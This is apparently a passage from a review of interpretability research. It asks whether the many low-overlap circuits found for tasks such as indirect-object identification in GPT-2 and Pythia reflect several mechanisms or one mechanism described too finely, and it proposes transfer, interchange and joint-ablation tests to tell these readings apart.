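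The team also swapped the residual stream at the last token position between prompts. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it may seem, because the figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was late in the network, and by then the stream may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms would pass this test if they wrote their answers in the same format.

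Removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44 per cent for the other six. If a separate circuit had been performing the same task, the model should have kept working, unless the removal also disrupted that circuit. The most likely explanation is that the 75 circuits are overlapping samples of one mechanism, with different minor connections in each.

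### Scoring whole components

The standard way of scoring circuits can hide these differences. Suppose a head sends its output to ten later components, and a circuit includes only one of those connections. If researchers score the circuit by its connections, the head's clean activity reaches only one component, but if they score it by its components, the activity reaches all ten, nine of them through connections that the search rejected.

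Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions. It ranged from 12 to 62 per cent when they scored connections, and from 51 to 99 per cent when they scored whole components. Scoring components raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. These figures are for the core, not the full circuits, but accuracy could be inflated in the same way in any study that selects connections and then tests components.

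### A check that the method can find two mechanisms

Failing to find specialisation means little if the method could never detect it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt set which rule applied. Under one rule, the model had to copy the token that had followed the query earlier in the prompt. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

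Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but not the table, and ablating the MLP layers there did the opposite. So before searching for any circuits, the team knew that the two rules used different parts of these six models.

| Comparison | Overlap between circuits | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, repeated searches | 79% | Accuracy ratio of 0.999 |
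| Different rules | 21% | Transfer efficiency of −6% |

The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are well separated, but it might miss partly separate mechanisms in a large pretrained model. In particular, it treats a connection as the same at every token position, so it could not detect two mechanisms that use one connection at different positions.

The main result also held for a second task, in which the five Pythia models had to choose between "is" and "are" to agree with a subject, with a transfer efficiency of 94 to 99 per cent. But both experiments changed only the frequency of the words. Franco and colleagues changed the wording of IOI prompts and found that the circuits for individual prompts fell into distinct families.

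### Two circuits that share almost nothing

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits with as little in common as possible. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who classified connections as AND, OR and additive gates.) Their program learns which of GPT-2's connections to keep. It favours small circuits that give the right answer when everything else is set to zero, and without which the rest of the network can't do the task. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections.

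| IOI task | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1 per cent of their combined total. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other sets of tasks, the overlap between two successful circuits ranged from 5 to 11 per cent. The team also found 20 circuits for IOI. Of the 7,382 connections used by at least one of them, only 11 appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, 20 of 6,560 connections did.

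Chen and colleagues conclude that a network contains many mechanisms for one task, all active in normal operation, rather than backups that become active only after damage. But in their own table, removing circuit A reduces accuracy to slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 connections and most of the rest of the network remain. Perhaps the 96 missing connections are crucial to B, or activity elsewhere in the network overwhelms it. The experiment shows that B can do the task when the rest of the network is silent, but it doesn't establish that B does so in normal operation.

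Two further results suggest that the circuits are less different than they look. First, picking the right one of two names is an easy standard to meet. With another search method, the lowest overlap between two circuits was 6 per cent when the team trained them only to pick the right name, and 34 per cent when it trained them to match the model's full output. Second, the overlap between circuits A and B, and between similar pairs, was much higher when the team counted shared components instead of shared connections.

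### A circuit with three connections

Chen and colleagues compared their IOI circuits and found one with only three connections. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values that attention head 10.7 copies, and from that head to the output. By itself, this circuit picks the right name 86.7 per cent of the time.

This is surprising because head 10.7 normally suppresses the name it attends to. But the circuit cuts off the inputs that normally determine where the head attends, so the head probably attends to every position equally. It would then suppress John twice and Mary once, leaving Mary ahead. If that is right, the circuit solves the task by counting names, which is not how the 26-head IOI circuit works. Its success in isolation would then not show how the network normally does the task.

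The team also removed these three connections from the full network. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. The connections form a chain, so removing one already breaks the circuit. The much larger loss after removing a second must come from other routes that use the same connections.

When the team banned all three connections, they could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task, but they could find one for each order of the names. They infer that no connection is necessary. However, fixing the order makes the task easier. If the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, a circuit can output it without detecting which name occurs twice. The circuits for separate orders may use shortcuts that would fail on prompts that mix the orders.

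### The low-overlap theorem

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about circuits with little overlap. Let Jₑ(x) be what connection e contributes to the logits on prompt x, and let γ be the smallest lead that the full model's preferred answer has over its closest rival on any prompt. The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Each connection adds its contribution to the residual stream, and normalisation has no effect.
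- On the task's prompts, a circuit's effect on the logits is approximately the sum of its connections' contributions.
- Two sets of connections, E_A and E_B, overlap very little but have nearly equal total contributions. On every prompt and for every logit, the sum of Jₑ(x) over E_A differs from the sum over E_B by at most δ.
- Each circuit's logits differ from the full model's by at most δ, where δ is less than γ/2.

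Both circuits therefore give the same answers as the full model. If the preferred answer leads by γ and no logit moves by more than δ, it still leads by at least γ − 2δ, which is above zero. For example, if the lead is 3 and no logit moves by more than 1, the answer still leads by at least 1.

Most of the dispute is about the third and fourth assumptions. The proof supports the third with a counting argument, which divides the possible effects on the logits into small boxes of width δ. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall in the same box, and if there are far more, some pair in the same box must also have little overlap.

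But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of prompts. In the proof's simplified picture, each head and MLP layer has one removable connection, so GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 removable connections and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. If the task has 78 prompts and two logits matter on each, a circuit has 156 values to match, and the proof allows for at least 2¹⁵⁶ boxes. Circuits then don't outnumber boxes, so the argument doesn't guarantee that any two circuits share a box. Even if two circuits share a box, they match each other but not necessarily the full model, so both could be equally bad at the task.

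The theorem is therefore best understood as conditional. If a network has redundant connections of the right kind, it has several faithful circuits with little overlap. Experiments are needed to determine whether a real network has such connections.

### Different neurons that change the same answer

Besides the study of 12 neurons that hardly vary, Yavuz ran a second study on questions that take two steps. One is "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar".

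The answer flipped on 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. It never flipped when Yavuz overwrote 12 random neurons. Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 chosen neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. For some other questions, a single neuron was enough.

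Yavuz then looked for two subsets with no neurons in common that could each flip the answer. Such pairs existed for 3 of the 10 questions that the full group flipped in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. They were more common when the right answer's lead was small, existing for 13 of 15 questions where it led by less than 4 logits and 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the dividing line of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation.

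Simple arithmetic could produce the same pattern. The neurons' effects roughly added up, although groups had somewhat less effect than the sum of their members' individual effects. Suppose that each of 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5 logits. If the lead is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so many pairs of subsets that flip it share no neurons. If the lead is 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine share at least six. The answer therefore seems to have many separate causes only when the lead is smaller, even though the neurons do the same thing in both cases.

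The study also concerns ways to change an answer, which may differ from the ways the model produces it. Overwriting the neurons with activity from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the lead considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. The selected neurons were still fairly specific to their own question. They worked about as well when Yavuz reworded the question, but had little effect on other questions, even with activity from those questions' own first steps.

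### Choosing the right level of detail

The argument that apparently different circuits are one mechanism described in too much detail draws on proportionality, a principle Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992. Under this principle, a cause should be specific enough to produce its effect but no more specific than necessary. In Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, so the triangle's being red is a better cause than its being scarlet.

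Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) expressed a similar idea as two conditions: the effect would occur if the cause did, and would not occur if the cause did not. Woodward applies the principle to variables, which should capture the changes that would alter the effect without distinguishing between states that make no difference to it.

In the network described earlier, three components, numbered 1, 2 and 3, copy the input, and the output appears when at least two of them are active. A search for minimal circuits could return {1, 2}, {1, 3} or {2, 3}, and each pair produces the output without the third component. The table compares three candidate causes across the eight possible combinations of active and inactive components.

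| Candidate cause | Is it enough for the output? | Does the output require it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 are active | Yes | No: 1 and 3, or 2 and 3, also produce it |
| At least one component is active | No: one alone does not produce it | Yes |
| At least two components are active | Yes | Yes |

Only the last candidate is proportional to the output. Naming {1, 2} as the mechanism is the same mistake as saying that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was scarlet. The three circuits are three ways for at least two components to be active. Similarly, countless arrangements of molecules give a gas the same temperature, but physicists still explain temperature by the molecules' average energy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing John Bickle's work.

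### Whether coarse descriptions make unity too cheap

We cannot count mechanisms by proportionality alone, because a coarse enough description can turn any set of mechanisms into one. Suppose another network ran both of the routes available to the small transformers at once, copying from the prompt and using a memorised table, and both gave the same answer. The description "at least one route gives this answer" would then be proportional to the answer, although the two routes use different parts and do different things.

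Colin Klein's work on scientific kinds suggests a reply. A good category should let us extend what we learn about some members to the others. "Brittle" does this poorly, because what materials scientists learn about brittle steel seldom applies to brittle glass. "At least two components are active" meets the standard in the three-component network, because we can predict from it that any component can replace any other, and that the network will still work after losing any one component but fail after losing any two.

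The description "at least one route gives this answer" does not let us predict what happens when the prompt changes. If a researcher changes the token that followed the query earlier in the prompt, the copying route gives a new answer and the memorised route does not, so we can infer little about one route from how the other behaves. To explain much, a coarse description has to predict more than the output researchers used to define it, just as an alignment between a network and an algorithm has to work on new inputs.

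On this reply, the number of mechanisms depends on the range of prompts and interventions. If two routes agree on every prompt that matters for a researcher's purpose, it may be reasonable to treat them as one for that purpose, though wider tests could still reveal two.

### Tests that can separate the readings

Three kinds of experiment can help to decide between one mechanism, several mechanisms and an artefact of the search.

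| Experiment | One mechanism described too finely | Several mechanisms | Artefact of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer: run each circuit on the other's prompts | Both work | Each fails if it serves only its own prompts | Both work, and repeated searches on the same prompts differ just as much |
| Interchange: swap an intermediate state between runs | Later steps use it normally | Later steps may fail or give a different answer | Later steps use it normally |
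| Joint ablation: remove the parts that differ, separately and together | Loss depends on how much goes, not on which circuit it comes from | Either circuit can go, but damage to both is fatal | Little loss in any case |

Transfer can show that two circuits do not specialise in different inputs, but it cannot rule out two mechanisms that both operate on every input, because each would also work on the other's prompts. Interchange is most informative at an intermediate step, before the network has produced its answer. For IOI, a researcher could swap the signal about where the repeated name first appeared and check whether the name movers respond to it as usual.

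Joint ablation, which removes several circuits together, is the most direct test for degeneracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their other results fit both several independent pathways and a single mechanism that many circuits can describe. They say that only joint ablation could provide specific evidence of independent pathways.

It matters which parts a researcher removes together. Suppose a network has four heads. In one version, the output needs any two of them. In another, it needs either heads 1 and 2 or heads 3 and 4.

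| Heads removed | Any two heads are enough | Two separate pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Output survives | Output survives |
| 1 and 3 | Output survives | Output lost |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Output lost | Output lost |

Removing one whole circuit gives the same result whether the behaviour has two separate mechanisms or one shared mechanism. Removing one head from each pair distinguishes the two cases, because it breaks both separate mechanisms but leaves enough of a shared one to produce the behaviour.

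The same experiment would help with circuits A and B in GPT-2. A researcher could keep their 96 shared connections and separately remove the 1,062 found only in A, the 1,193 found only in B, and a similar number drawn from both sets. If the behaviour persisted after each of the first two removals but not after the third, that would be good evidence of two working routes. The researcher would also need to check that the remaining route was already contributing before the removal, because a backup that becomes active only after damage could produce the same result.
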